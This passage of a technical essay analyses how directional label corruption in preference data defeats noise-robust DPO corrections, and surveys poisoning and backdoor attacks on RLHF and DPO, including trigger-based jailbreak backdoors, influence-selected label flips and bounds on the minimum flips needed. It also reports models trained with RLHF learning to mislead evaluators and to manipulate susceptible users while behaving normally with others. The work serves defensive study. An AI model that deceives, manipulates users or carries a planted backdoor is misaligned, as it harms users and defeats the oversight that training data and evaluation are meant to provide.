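The threshold applies to any set of pairs that the model can treat separately from the rest, and such a set can be much smaller than the full set of safety pairs. If 100 of the safety pairs concern medicine doses and the model learns that topic separately, slightly more than 40 flips, about 0.4% of the dataset, reverse the preference there. The average over all 1,000 safety pairs would still favour safe responses.

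The claim that directional corruption defeats noise-robust losses is therefore true only above this local threshold. Below it, the model still favours the safer response, but less strongly. With 300 labels flipped, $q$ is 0.6 and DPO fits a safety margin of 0.41. If the developer enters the correct overall flip rate of 3%, cDPO fits 0.38 and rDPO 0.43. All three margins are positive but far below the clean value of 2.20. rDPO recovers almost none of the lost margin because it corrects for a 3% flip rate in a group where 30% of the labels were flipped.

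How much a weaker preference matters depends on the policy before training. In DPO, a margin $m$ multiplies the odds of one response against the other by $e^{m/\beta}$, relative to the reference policy. At $\beta = 0.1$, the value in Nishimori and colleagues' experiments, the safety margin from clean labels would multiply the odds of the safer response by about 3.5 billion. With 300 labels flipped, the factor is about 58. With 700 flipped, the odds fall by a factor of about a million. These values hold at the optimum, and real training may stop well short of it. A factor of 58 is enough to make the safer response much more likely if the reference policy gave both responses similar probability, but not if it made the unsafe response a thousand times more likely.

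### Why a uniform correction keeps the wrong majority

The table's pattern doesn't depend on the numbers chosen. Subtracting one half from each of the minimiser formulas gives

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{DPO:}\quad & \sigma(m) - \tfrac12 = q - \tfrac12,\\
\text{cDPO:}\quad & \sigma(m) - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)\left(q - \tfrac12\right),\\
\text{rDPO:}\quad & \sigma(m) - \tfrac12 = \frac{q - \tfrac12}{1-2\varepsilon}.
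\end{aligned}
$$

For any $\varepsilon$ below one half, both corrections multiply $q - \tfrac12$ by a positive number, which changes the size of the lead but not its sign. They therefore preserve the correct order under random flips, but they also preserve the wrong order when directional corruption has reversed it.

Symmetric losses behave the same way. Their average over a group is $(2q-1)\,\ell(m)$ plus a constant. At $q = 0.2$ the factor $2q - 1$ is −0.6, so minimising the average maximises $\ell(m)$. The sigmoid loss therefore drives the safety margin towards minus infinity. With the ramp loss, a clipped straight line that Nishimori and colleagues also tested, the average reaches its minimum at any margin of −1 or below.

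A more general argument covers losses that nobody has written down yet. Suppose a loss $L$ applies one rule to every label, so that a group's average loss is

$$q\,L(m) + (1-q)\,L(-m).$$

Swapping $q$ and $1-q$ in this expression has the same effect as changing the sign of $m$, so the margin the loss fits at $q = 0.2$ is the negative of the one it fits at $q = 0.8$. Any such loss that learns the right preference from honest annotators who split 80 to 20 therefore learns the wrong one from the corrupted safety group.

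Nishimori and colleagues' own theory implies the same failure. They call a loss classification-calibrated if its minimiser always sides with the majority label, and they prove that every such loss ranks responses correctly, assuming that the majority label agrees with the true reward on every pair. Once directional flips pass the threshold, the majority label on the safety pairs favours the unsafe response, so minimising a calibrated loss reverses the correct ranking on those pairs. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, list calibration among the strengths of their newer correction for DPO, but with noisy labels it is a strength only where the observed majority is right.

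A loss can avoid the problem in the mirror argument by treating pairs differently. Xu and colleagues give each pair its own estimated flip rate, and when the estimate exceeds one half, their loss can reverse the direction of the update on that pair. They point out that cDPO and rDPO cannot do this because they apply uniform corrections. For the invented dataset, the right correction would be to divide the safety group's observed rate by $1-\rho = 2/9$, which turns 0.2 back into 0.9, and leave the other group unchanged. But the developer would have to know which group was corrupted, in which direction and by how much, and a method that uses only the labels cannot distinguish these flips from genuine preferences for the riskier response.

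### What happens when pairs share parameters

So far each group has had its own margin. A real model uses the same weights for every pair, so clean labels in one group can affect what it learns about another. Theorists usually study this with a *log-linear policy*, which describes each response by a fixed list of features $\psi(x,y)$ and gives it a probability proportional to $e^{\theta\cdot\psi(x,y)}$. Training adjusts only the weights $\theta$.

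Let $v = \psi(x,y_w) - \psi(x,y_l)$ be the feature difference between the better and the worse response, and let $z$ be the model's margin between them. A correct label contributes $-\beta\,\sigma(-z)\,v$ to the gradient of the DPO loss. A flipped label contributes $+\beta\,\sigma(z)\,v$. Since $\sigma(z) + \sigma(-z) = 1$, the change from one to the other is

$$\beta\,\sigma(z)\,v + \beta\,\sigma(-z)\,v = \beta v.$$

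*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proved this identity and based its analysis of attacks on it. The shift doesn't depend on $\theta$, so a flip pulls the model in the same direction and with the same strength at every training step. At a margin of 3, for example, the flip removes a correct pull of 0.05 and adds a wrong one of 0.95. At a margin of −3 it removes 0.95 and adds 0.05, so the total is 1 in both cases.

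Linear reward models have the same property. For other DPO policies, a flip still shifts the gradient by an exact amount, but that amount changes as the model trains.

Because the shifts are fixed, they can be added. If each of $N$ pairs flips with probability $\varepsilon$, the expected total is $\varepsilon N \beta\,\bar v$, where $\bar v$ is the average preferred-minus-rejected difference over the whole dataset. Random flips therefore counteract all the preferences in the labels proportionally. If someone instead selects $K$ pairs to flip whose difference is the safety direction $v_s$, the total is $K\beta\,v_s$, which has no helpfulness component.

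To see what this does in the worked example, give the model two features, one for helpfulness and one for safety, and let each pair differ by one unit of the relevant feature. Adding up the gradient over all groups $g$ of $n_g$ comparable pairs separates it into two parts:

$$\beta \sum_g n_g\left(\sigma(m_g) - \tfrac12\right)v_g \;-\; \beta E, \qquad E = \sum_g n_g\left(q_g - \tfrac12\right)v_g.$$

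The first part doesn't depend on the labels, which enter only through the vector $E$. For the clean data, $E$ is (3600, 400), where the first component is helpfulness and the second is safety. The 700 random flips shorten $E$ to (3096, 344) without changing its direction. The 700 directional flips do change its direction, giving (3600, −300).

By the sign formulas above, cDPO multiplies $E$ by $1-2\varepsilon$ and rDPO divides $E$ by it. Dividing (3096, 344) by 0.86 recovers (3600, 400), which is why rDPO works on random flips. Dividing (3600, −300) by 0.86 gives about (4186, −349), a longer vector in the same wrong direction. The direction stays the same for any number of features.

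Stopping early wouldn't avoid the problem either. At the reference policy, all margins are zero and the first part of the gradient is zero, so the first step follows $E$. In this example, that step already lowers the safety weight.

Selected flips do most damage when their shifts point the same way. Yang and colleagues measure this with the *coherence* $\mu$, the largest absolute cosine between the shifts of any two pairs. Their certificates of robustness imply that $K$ flips can move the gradient by at most

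$$B\sqrt{K + \mu K(K-1)},$$

where $B$ is the length of the largest single shift. With 700 flips the limit is about 26 times $B$ if all the shifts are at right angles, and 700 times $B$ if they can line up perfectly. Safety pairs may well be closer to the second case, because so many of them contrast some form of refusal or warning with some form of compliance. That is a guess about typical data, though, and Yang and colleagues did not measure it.

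Sharing parameters can rescue the corrupted pairs or spread the error to clean ones. Add $n$ honest safety pairs on new topics to the dataset, again with $p = 0.9$, and suppose that the model has a single safety feature and must give old and new pairs the same margin. The labels then pool, and the observed rate for all safety pairs together is

$$\frac{200 + 0.9\,n}{1000 + n}.$$

The pooled rate exceeds one half when $n$ is above 750. With 2,000 honest pairs the rate is 0.67 and the margin is 0.69, so the model ranks even the corrupted pairs correctly. With 500 honest pairs the rate is 0.43 and the margin is −0.27. The model then scores the riskier response higher on the new topics too, although their labels were not corrupted and 450 of the 500 favour the safer response. If the model could separate the topics, those pairs would keep their margin of 2.20.

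Helpfulness pairs can also help or hurt, depending on what the shared feature represents. If the model's only feature is overall quality, pooling all 10,000 pairs gives a rate of 0.83, and the safer response scores higher. If the only feature is how fully a response does what the user asked, a higher value makes responses better in the helpfulness pairs but more dangerous in the safety pairs. Then 82% of the clean labels already favour compliance, and the directional flips raise this to 89%.

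Language models have far more than one feature, so complete pooling is unrealistic. A large model that trains for long enough can probably tell most topics apart. This would limit how far the error spreads from a corrupted topic, but it would also mean that clean labels on other topics do little to correct the error.

### Does SymPO's reduction cover these flips?

In the journal version of the paper that introduced SymPO, Nishimori and colleagues write that "asymmetric preference noise can be effectively treated as symmetric noise", which seems to contradict all this. Flips that favour unsafe responses are asymmetric in the everyday sense of the word. If the result covered them, a symmetric loss would be enough to handle them.

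The paper defines asymmetric noise more narrowly. Let $y = +1$ when the first-listed response is better and $y = -1$ when the second is. The noise model has two flip rates, both below one half: $\varepsilon_p$ for pairs with $y = +1$ and $\varepsilon_n$ for pairs with $y = -1$. Neither rate depends on the prompt or the content of the responses. The asymmetry is only between list positions, so shuffling the order within each pair leaves a single average flip rate.

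Averaging the two flip rates is harmless under the condition given earlier, that listing order is unrelated to the responses' properties. Under a symmetric loss, a pair with flip rate $\eta$ has weight $1 - 2\eta$, so pairs whose better response came first have weight $1-2\varepsilon_p$ and the others have weight $1-2\varepsilon_n$. One average weight can replace both only if the two sets of pairs are indistinguishable to the model, and a random listing order ensures that they are.

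When flips depend on content, the average weight can be positive even though some pairs have negative weights. In the 10,000-pair example, the 9,000 helpfulness pairs and the 100 safety pairs whose honest label favoured the riskier response have weight 1. The other 900 safety pairs flip at a rate of 0.78 and have weight −0.56, so minimising the loss trains the model to rank them wrongly. The average weight is still 0.86, the same as 7% random flips would give.

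The paper's example of an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's output to GPT-3.5's has the same problem. On pairs where GPT-3.5's answer is better, the flip rate is 1, which is outside the range that the proof allows. If GPT-4 is better in 80% of pairs, the average flip rate is only 20%, which looks like mild noise, but every label favours GPT-4. A model that can recognise GPT-4's style learns to prefer it every time, including on the 20% of pairs where GPT-3.5's answer is better. Directional corruption works the same way, except that the labels favour the riskier response instead of GPT-4's.

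So the reduction is valid for errors that depend on position if the listing order is random, but not for errors that depend on safety.

All of Nishimori and colleagues' training experiments stay within that scope because they flip pairs at random. One used pairs of handwritten digits in which the larger digit should usually be preferred. With 40% of labels flipped, the model trained with the sigmoid loss ranked 68.8% of test pairs correctly, compared with 58.3% for the logistic loss. In another experiment, the team trained Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback with the same share of flips. Training with the sigmoid loss gave a win rate of 60.7% against reference responses, compared with 55.5% for plain DPO.

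These are real gains against random flips. rDPO was given the true flip rate but reached only 55.2% on UltraFeedback, which is no better than plain DPO and much worse than its result on Chowdhury and colleagues' sentiment task. The rDPO formula in the paper's appendix adds the loss for the opposite label when it should subtract it. This may be only a misprint, but it makes the rDPO comparison harder to trust.

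Yang and colleagues, who propose a defence against chosen flips, note that earlier robust versions of RLHF and DPO mainly address random noise or shifts in the distribution of preferences.

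## How directional corruption arises and how few labels it needs

An annotator who means no harm can still make errors that all favour one kind of response. Suppose a user writes, "I've got flu, so I'm going to finish off my leftover antibiotics." One response agrees and gives a day-by-day schedule. The other explains that antibiotics don't work on viruses and suggests rest and fluids. An annotator with no medical training might well choose the first because it agrees with the user, sounds certain and looks more complete.

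### Honest habits that push errors one way

A preference for agreement causes a labelling error only when the agreeable response is the worse one, so every error it causes favours the agreeable response. The same is true of a preference for confidence or apparent completeness.

For example, suppose annotators check the facts on 40% of pairs and otherwise choose the more agreeable response. In 90% of pairs that response is also correct, so the label is right either way. In the other 10%, the label is right only if the annotator checks. The overall error rate is 6%, but the observed rate $q$ of correct labels among the conflicting pairs is only 0.4. A model that can distinguish these pairs from the rest learns to rank the agreeable, wrong response first, and none of the uniform corrections in the previous section changes that.

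These labels usually record what the annotators sincerely preferred. They count as flips only when compared with an outside standard, such as the facts or the developer's safety rules. The clean rate $p$ then has to mean how often a well-informed annotator who follows those rules would favour the better response.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave the best-known early evidence in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear). They used a list of features to describe about 15,000 response pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, then fitted a model to predict which response annotators preferred. Other things being equal, matching the user's views was one of the strongest predictors that a response would be preferred. Truthful responses were also more likely to be preferred. In a separate test on common misconceptions, people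 sometimes preferred a well-written response that endorsed the misconception to one that corrected it.

Later work found the same tendency among ordinary users. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments on personal conflicts with 1,604 participants. Participants rated sycophantic responses as higher in quality, although those responses left them surer that they were right and less willing to make amends. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model noticeably more flattering. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably contributed to the change. These ratings carry the same bias, although they are not preference pairs.

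Training can also make the next round of labels worse. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers were correct. RLHF made the answers more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on questions about long passages and by 18.3 points on programming tasks. If a developer collected new comparisons of such a model's answers, the additional errors would mostly favour convincing wrong answers. Evaluators with more time or better tools might catch more of these answers.

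Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) extended the idea in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the model learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving normally with everyone else. As with the small groups in the previous section, an average over all users would hide the manipulation.

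Most of this evidence concerns accuracy rather than safety. The errors on misconceptions, reading passages and programs are structured flips, and they become directional corruption only where a wrong answer is dangerous, as in the antibiotics example. Flattery about personal conflicts is an intermediate case, and a preference for jokes or long answers is a matter of style.

The clearest evidence of a bias against safety comes from *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026), which examines what seven preference datasets reward. It uses sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal representation into features that people can often interpret, so the candidate features don't have to be chosen in advance. Users of LMArena, a public site for comparing chatbots, tended to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Some of the refusals were probably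 unnecessary, and votes against those would be correct, but the remaining votes against refusals are directional corruption that arose without an attacker.

### Triggered attacks on DPO and PPO

Research on deliberate corruption is mostly about *backdoors*. The attacker adds a *trigger*, a particular word or phrase, to some prompts and labels the harmful response as preferred. The trained model is meant to behave safely unless the prompt contains the trigger. Unlike a pure flip, a poisoned pair therefore has an edited prompt as well as a flipped label.

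On ordinary safety pairs, an attacker has to outnumber the honest labels. Adding a trigger to the prompt removes this requirement if no honest annotator has labelled prompts containing it. The attacker then supplies every label for those prompts and needs only enough pairs for the model to learn the pattern.

In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023), the attacker is an annotator who writes prompts and labels the responses. The experiments used Llama 2 models and the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. When the backdoor trigger was present, a reward model's accuracy at recognising the safer response fell from 75% to 44% with 0.5% of the data poisoned, and to about 30% with 4% poisoned. Accuracy on prompts without the trigger was largely unaffected even with 10% poisoned, so a normal test would not have revealed the attack.

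Transferring the behaviour to the language model was harder. Developers often run the second stage of RLHF with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), in which the language model writes its own responses and the reward model scores them. The attacker cannot label those responses, and the language model has to produce harmful ones before it can be rewarded for them. Rando and Tramèr found that the attacker had to mislabel around 5% of the data for the backdoor to survive both stages, in models of up to 13 billion parameters. This assumes that both stages use the same prompts. Fewer mislabelled examples were enough when training ran for more epochs (passes through the data) or the attack covered a single harmful topic.

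DPO trains the model on preference pairs in a single stage. In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) used the same 42,537 harmlessness pairs and reported that poisoning 0.5% of them, about 212 pairs, was enough to produce harmful responses to triggered prompts. They compare this with the at least 4% needed for PPO, which is slightly below Rando and Tramèr's figure.

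The two figures differ in both the training algorithm and how the labels were chosen. The 0.5% figure applies when the attacker selects the most influential labels, whereas the PPO figure is for labels chosen at random. The table separates the two effects, using results for Llama 2 7B after five epochs. Its first measure is GPT-4's harmfulness rating from 1 to 5, and its second is how much a clean reward model's score falls when the trigger is added.

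| Pairs poisoned | Rating, random labels | Rating, selected labels | Score drop, random labels | Score drop, selected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 | 0.08 | 2.46 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 | 0.36 | 2.95 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 | 3.02 | 5.55 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 | 4.26 | 5.80 |

When the poisoned labels are chosen at random, DPO also needs about 4%, so most of the apparent gap between DPO and PPO comes from how the labels are selected. Choosing which labels to poison may still help more against DPO, because Rando and Tramèr gained almost nothing by poisoning only the most harmful conversations when they attacked reward models. The ratings are also rather noisy, since random poisoning scores lower at 5% than at 4% even though the drop in the reward model's score keeps growing.

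Which pairs are most influential also depends on the model. The most influential pairs for Llama 2 had almost no overlap with those for Mistral 7B or Gemma 7B, although the last two models shared 22% of their top 0.5%. An attacker who doesn't know which model the developer will train would probably do worse than the table suggests.

Without a trigger, the attack needed far more labels. On Mistral 7B, flipping a selected 25% of the pairs had about the same effect as flipping 50% at random, and Pathmanathan and colleagues call such a share impractical. Flipping half the labels at random leaves no information about which response is safer, so the selected flips may only have removed the model's safety training. The dataset also contains only harmlessness comparisons. If these made up a tenth of a larger dataset and the model treated them separately, the same number of flips would be 2.5% of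 the total rather than 25%.

### How the effect varies with share and model size

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) tested 21 models with two kinds of triggered attack, mostly against DPO. In *content injection*, the attacker rewrites the preferred response to mention a chosen brand or political topic but leaves the label unchanged. In *alignment deterioration*, the attacker flips the label by swapping the preferred and rejected responses, in order to damage one quality, such as helpfulness or truthfulness.

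For content injection, they varied the poisoned share $r$ from 0.01% to 5% and found a log-linear relationship. For Llama-3-8B and mentions of Tesla, the fitted line is

$$\log f = 143.37\,r - 7.41,$$

where $f$ is the frequency of mentions. Each additional percentage point of poisoned data multiplies the frequency by about 4.2. Fu and colleagues conclude that even a small amount of poison can change behaviour dramatically, but their formula implies something milder at the low end. At 0.1%, it raises the frequency by about 15% from a starting point of 0.06%. At 3% the predicted frequency is 4.5%, and at 5% it is 79%. They did not fit a curve of this kind for flipped labels.

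Larger models were not reliably safer, and Fu and colleagues describe the pattern as mixed. Under content injection, the average success score for the Qwen-2.5 family rose from 8 at 0.5 billion parameters to 78 at 14 billion, with a dip at an intermediate size, while the score for the Yi-1.5 family fell from 2.3 at 6 billion to 0.7 at 9 billion.

Their results for flipped labels look more consistent. In all six families tested at more than one size, average damage was greater for the largest model than for the smallest. In Qwen-2.5, it rose with each increase in model size, from 16.3 points to 30.9. This may be because larger models start with higher scores, which can fall further. The main flipping experiments used UltraFeedback, whose ratings cover helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following but not safety.

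A smaller comparison on HH-RLHF did include harmlessness. With Llama-2-7B, triggered flips lowered the harmlessness score by 22.7 points under DPO and 19.4 under rDPO, and the helpfulness score by 37.2 and 37.7. rDPO gave little protection, as expected of a uniform correction. IPO limited the drops to 15.9 for harmlessness and 29.5 for helpfulness, but it also changed the model's behaviour more when the trigger was absent.

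A trigger can also be an ordinary feature of a prompt, such as a year. In another test, Fu and colleagues attached the years 2022 and 2023 to clean prompts and 2024 and 2025 to poisoned ones. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score was about 63 for the clean years and 27 for the poisoned ones. It was also low for 2026 and 2027, at about 28 and 32, though neither year appeared in training. A consistent error tied to such a feature can therefore spread beyond the cases in the data.

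### The minimum number of flips

Experiments show that a particular attack worked, but not whether a smaller one could have. Two theoretical papers give bounds on how small an attack can be when the attacker can flip existing labels but cannot change any text. These bounds apply to any target policy, safe or unsafe.

Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, start with a reward model that gives each response a score linear in $n$ fixed features. If the dataset has many more than $n$ pairs, different sets of labels can produce exactly the same reward model, so an attack may use more flips than it needs. Write the attack's label changes as a vector $d$ with one entry per pair, and let $\hat d$ be the part that affects the trained model (the projection of $d$ onto the space spanned by the features). Then any attack with the same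 result needs at least

$$\frac{\lVert \hat d\rVert_2^2}{\lVert \hat d\rVert_\infty}$$

flips, where the numerator is the sum of the squared entries and the denominator is the largest entry in absolute value. A matching upper bound shows how far the cost can fall. The proofs allow fractional label changes and assume that training finds the exact optimum.

On real data, Kusaka and colleagues could reduce the number of flipped labels only modestly. They began with an attack that flips 5% of labels to make a model's answers longer. They could remove 20 to 30% of the flips on HH-RLHF (160,800 pairs), 8 to 13% on PKU-SafeRLHF (73,907 pairs), and none on a dataset of 3,820 pairs. The smaller attacks still lengthened answers, though on HH-RLHF by less than the original attack. None of the attacks was designed to produce unsafe answers.

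The theory also implies that an attacker must flip more labels to reach a given target when the model's fixed features are richer. This guarantee no longer applies when the whole network is fine-tuned, because the features change too. Kusaka and colleagues show that in the worst case an attack on such a model can need far fewer flipped labels. The theory therefore does not imply that larger models are safer, which would contradict the flipping results in *PoisonBench*.

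Yang and colleagues derive a different bound from the constant gradient shift described in the previous section. Let $g^\dagger$ be the gradient of the clean loss at the attacker's target policy. It measures how strongly the clean labels would pull a model away from that target. If the attacker tolerates a remaining gradient of size $\delta$, the number of flips $K$ must satisfy

$$K \ge \frac{\lVert g^\dagger\rVert - \delta}{2\beta}.$$

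The $2\beta$ is the largest shift that one flip can cause when features have length at most one.

The worked example with 1,000 safety pairs provides a check on both results. For a target with an observed rate of 0.2, the clean labels contribute a gradient of size $700\beta$ opposing the target. Each flip shifts the gradient by exactly $\beta$, so the attacker needs 700 flips, which matches Kusaka and colleagues' formula. For a tie, both calculations give 400. Choosing the labels more cleverly would not reduce these numbers, because the safety pairs are all alike.

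Yang and colleagues note that a smaller $\beta$ weakens the effect of each flipped label, but Pathmanathan and colleagues found that models trained with a smaller $\beta$ were easier to poison. These findings are compatible because a smaller $\beta$ also weakens the effect of the clean labels and lets the same margin produce a larger change in the policy.

An attack limited to $K$ label flips must fail when even the most favourable combination of flips is too weak to offset $g^\dagger$. Yang and colleagues prove that no choice of $K$ labels will succeed if the coherence limit in the previous section is smaller than $\lVert g^\dagger\rVert - \delta$. A limit at or above this threshold doesn't show that a successful attack exists.

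These guarantees apply to log-linear DPO and to one specified target at a time, so a developer would have to check every policy of concern separately. The tests on real preferences were also very small, with 7 flips in 50 pairs and 10 flips in 401 pairs. The researchers built each target so that a successful attack existed.

### Adding new pairs

An attacker who can add pairs but not alter existing ones must make twice as many changes to produce a tie. In the worked example, 400 flips were enough, because each flip removes a correct label as well as adding a wrong one. An attacker limited to additions needs 800 new pairs of the same kind. In general, a tie takes $n(2p-1)$ additions for a group of $n$ pairs, so the number grows in proportion to the group's size.

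Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, study this problem for an attacker who can write pairs with any difference in features. For both RLHF and DPO, they prove upper bounds on the number of pairs required, which grow linearly with the size of the existing dataset. Yang and colleagues describe this as showing that the attacker needs a number of pairs that scales with the dataset, but an upper bound shows only that this many pairs are enough, and fewer might also work.

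The lower bound for DPO subtracts the size of the existing dataset from a quantity based on the distance between the target and the reference policy. For a large dataset the result is negative and therefore uninformative, as Nika and colleagues acknowledge. They also suggest that DPO resists attack better than RLHF when the target is far from the reference policy, but this comparison has the same weakness because it uses the same lower bound.

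The linear rule in the worked example also assumes that new pairs compete with honest ones. Pairs with a trigger form a separate group, so the number needed might not grow with the rest of the data. The backdoor experiments above don't test this, because they vary the poisoned share while keeping dataset size fixed.

### Curated datasets and open feedback

In a curated dataset, where a developer hires annotators and gives them written rules, honest errors are the most likely source of directional corruption. Clear rules should prevent many mistakes about obvious dangers. They help less when an annotator cannot check a confident medical answer, and those errors will tend to cluster in specialist topics.

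Annotators could attack the data deliberately, but it would be difficult. Corrupting five percent of the harmlessness data means corrupting more than 2,100 pairs, which would probably take several people working together. One person could corrupt the 212 pairs used in the DPO attack, but that figure depends on choosing the best labels from the whole dataset, and an annotator sees only the pairs assigned to them. Someone with access to the finished file, such as a contractor or the host of a public copy, is better placed to carry out that attack. Rando and Tramèr point out that a developer could have one person write the prompt and another rank the responses. An attacker in one of those roles could not plant the backdoor alone.

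Collecting labels from the public removes some of these obstacles. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), which describes the site now called LMArena, reports about 240,000 votes from more than 90,000 users by January 2024, an average of fewer than three per user. Half a percent of those votes is 1,200, roughly what 450 users would cast at that average rate. Users write their own prompts, so they could include a trigger. The site uses a moderation tool to flag unsafe conversations, but checking the text doesn't reveal whether a vote went to the wrong response.

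Even so, bias among ordinary users is a more likely problem with open feedback than a coordinated attack. Movva and colleagues found that ordinary users' votes were biased against refusals, and a model trained on those votes without filtering would learn that bias.

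## Experiments that compare random with structured or targeted flips

The cleanest test of the derivation would be to train the same model on the same data at the same flip rate and change only which labels are flipped. Few experiments do this. Most of them use plain DPO or an ordinary reward model rather than cDPO or rDPO, but they still measure how much it matters which labels are flipped.

### Flips that favour short or long responses

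Cho, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Learning Where It Matters*, ran one of the most direct comparisons. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on Anthropic's HH data and flipped up to 40% of the labels, choosing the pairs either at random or by response length. The length-based flips trained the model to prefer shorter responses. They compared plain DPO with two methods that reweight the pairs. Dr. DPO gives more weight to pairs that the model finds easy to fit. Their own method, GAPO, gives less weight to pairs whose margin drops sharply after a small change to the model. The table gives the percentage of test pairs that each model ranked correctly.

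| Flip rate | DPO, random | DPO, by length | Dr. DPO, random | Dr. DPO, by length | GAPO, random | GAPO, by length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3 | 63.3 | 66.2 | 66.2 | 66.8 | 66.8 |
| 10% | 62.3 | 51.7 | 65.4 | 62.1 | 65.6 | 63.3 |
| 20% | 62.9 | 54.3 | 64.2 | 49.2 | 64.9 | 58.3 |
| 30% | 58.5 | 54.3 | 62.7 | 48.3 | 62.8 | 56.6 |
| 40% | 57.0 | 52.0 | 58.8 | 44.9 | 59.8 | 52.0 |

At a 10% flip rate, random flips cost plain DPO 1 point and length-based flips cost it 11.6.

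Dr. DPO beats plain DPO at every rate of random flips. Under length-based flips, it is still well ahead at 10%, but it falls below plain DPO from 20% upwards and scores below 50% when the flip rate reaches 40%. With enough data, random flips at these rates would not push a model's score below 50%, because most labels would still be correct. But a model that has learned to prefer short responses can easily score below 50%. If annotators chose the longer response in 55% of the test pairs, a model that always picked the shorter one would score 45%.

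Dr. DPO's weighting may explain the collapse. Yang and colleagues point out that if an attacker corrupts the easy pairs, giving those pairs extra weight can strengthen the corrupted signal. Length is easy to learn, so once enough labels follow the length rule, the flipped pairs may become the easy ones.

GAPO does best under length-based flips up to 30%, but at 40% it only matches plain DPO. Plain DPO scores lower at 10% than at 20% or 30%, so gaps of two or three points probably mean little. The flips in this experiment favour shorter responses, which can be refusals or dangerous instructions, and the experiment did not measure safety. It tests only whether errors that follow a learnable rule do more harm than scattered ones.

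The same team also trained a larger model, Mistral-7B, but flipped its labels only at random. With 20% of labels flipped, GAPO had a length-adjusted win rate of 27.8%, compared with 27.4% for Dr. DPO and 25.1% for SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference policy. Without added flips, GAPO and SimPO had reached 35.7% and 32.1%. GAPO stayed ahead of SimPO, but its win rate fell slightly more, by 7.9 points compared with 7.0.

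Afzali, Afsharrad and colleagues (2025), in *One Goal, Many Challenges*, tested the opposite bias on methods that included cDPO and rDPO. They trained Llama-2-7B on UltraFeedback data in which 30% or 50% of the labels favoured much longer responses. They measured the average length of the trained model's answers in tokens, and used GPT-4 to judge how often those answers beat the ones from before preference training.

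| Loss | Length at 30% | Length at 50% | Win rate at 30% | Win rate at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 407 | 418 | 36.2% | 35.5% |
| cDPO | 366 | 361 | 33.5% | 29.4% |
| rDPO | 450 | 472 | 57.0% | 58.3% |

The lengths follow the pattern of the worked example, in which rDPO enlarges a wrong preference and cDPO shrinks it. rDPO also had by far the highest win rate, possibly because it strengthened the honest preferences along with the biased ones, or because GPT-4 itself favours long answers. The experiment has no series with random flips, so it cannot separate the effect of the bias from rDPO's general tendency to produce larger margins.

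### Flips aimed at safety

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) compared random and safety-targeted flips at equal rates. They trained reward models based on the 1- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3.2 on about 102,000 pairs from two safety datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and WildGuardMix. They flipped 0.5% to 5% of the labels at random, according to a reward model's scores, or specifically to damage safety, and scored each model on the safety and chat parts of RewardBench. Without flips, the smaller model scored 92.3 on safety and 89.4 on chat, and the larger one 94.9 and 89.1.

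| Model | Flips | Safety at 0.5% | Safety at 5% | Chat at 0.5% | Chat at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | Random | 93.2 | 92.8 | 91.9 | 84.1 |
| 1B | Reward-based | 89.9 | 77.7 | 88.8 | 57.5 |
| 1B | Safety-targeted | 83.1 | 71.8 | 89.1 | 91.3 |
| 3B | Random | 94.7 | 93.9 | 90.2 | 84.6 |
| 3B | Reward-based | 93.2 | 81.1 | 86.6 | 54.5 |
| 3B | Safety-targeted | 86.9 | 75.1 | 90.8 | 90.5 |

About 510 safety-targeted flips, or 0.5% of the data, lowered the smaller model's safety score by 9 points, but ten times as many random flips did not lower it. At 5%, random flips lowered the chat score by about 5 points, while safety-targeted flips left it slightly higher. A developer who tracked only the chat score would conclude that the random errors were the more serious problem. The reward-based flips lowered both scores, so a developer could have detected them with either test.

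Even the worst safety score, 71.8, is well above 50, so these flips did not reverse the model's safety preferences as a whole. This is consistent with the derivation, because nearly all the training pairs concern safety, and with 90% agreement among honest annotators, reversing those preferences as a single group would require flipping about 40% of the data. The model may have reversed its preferences on some narrower topics or weakened them on many, and one average cannot distinguish these cases. Shi and colleagues used the ordinary logistic loss throughout and did not train a language model on the resulting rewards.

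Shi and colleagues also tried the opposite, removing pairs that seemed to work against safety. Removing 4% this way raised the smaller model's safety score from 92.3 to 94.2 and the larger model's from 94.9 to 96.5. Removing 4% at random gave 93.0 and 94.3. Targeted removal of 10% helped less than targeted removal of 4%, with scores of 93.4 and 95.8. They suggest that heavier removal also discards rare but informative borderline cases.

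These gains are much smaller than the damage from flips. The paper also reports two different safety scores for the same 8% removal (93.38 and 92.86 for the smaller model, 95.95 and 94.83 for the larger), so a gain of one point needs confirmation. The removal runs started with the original data, so they do not show whether the method could repair a dataset after a targeted attack.

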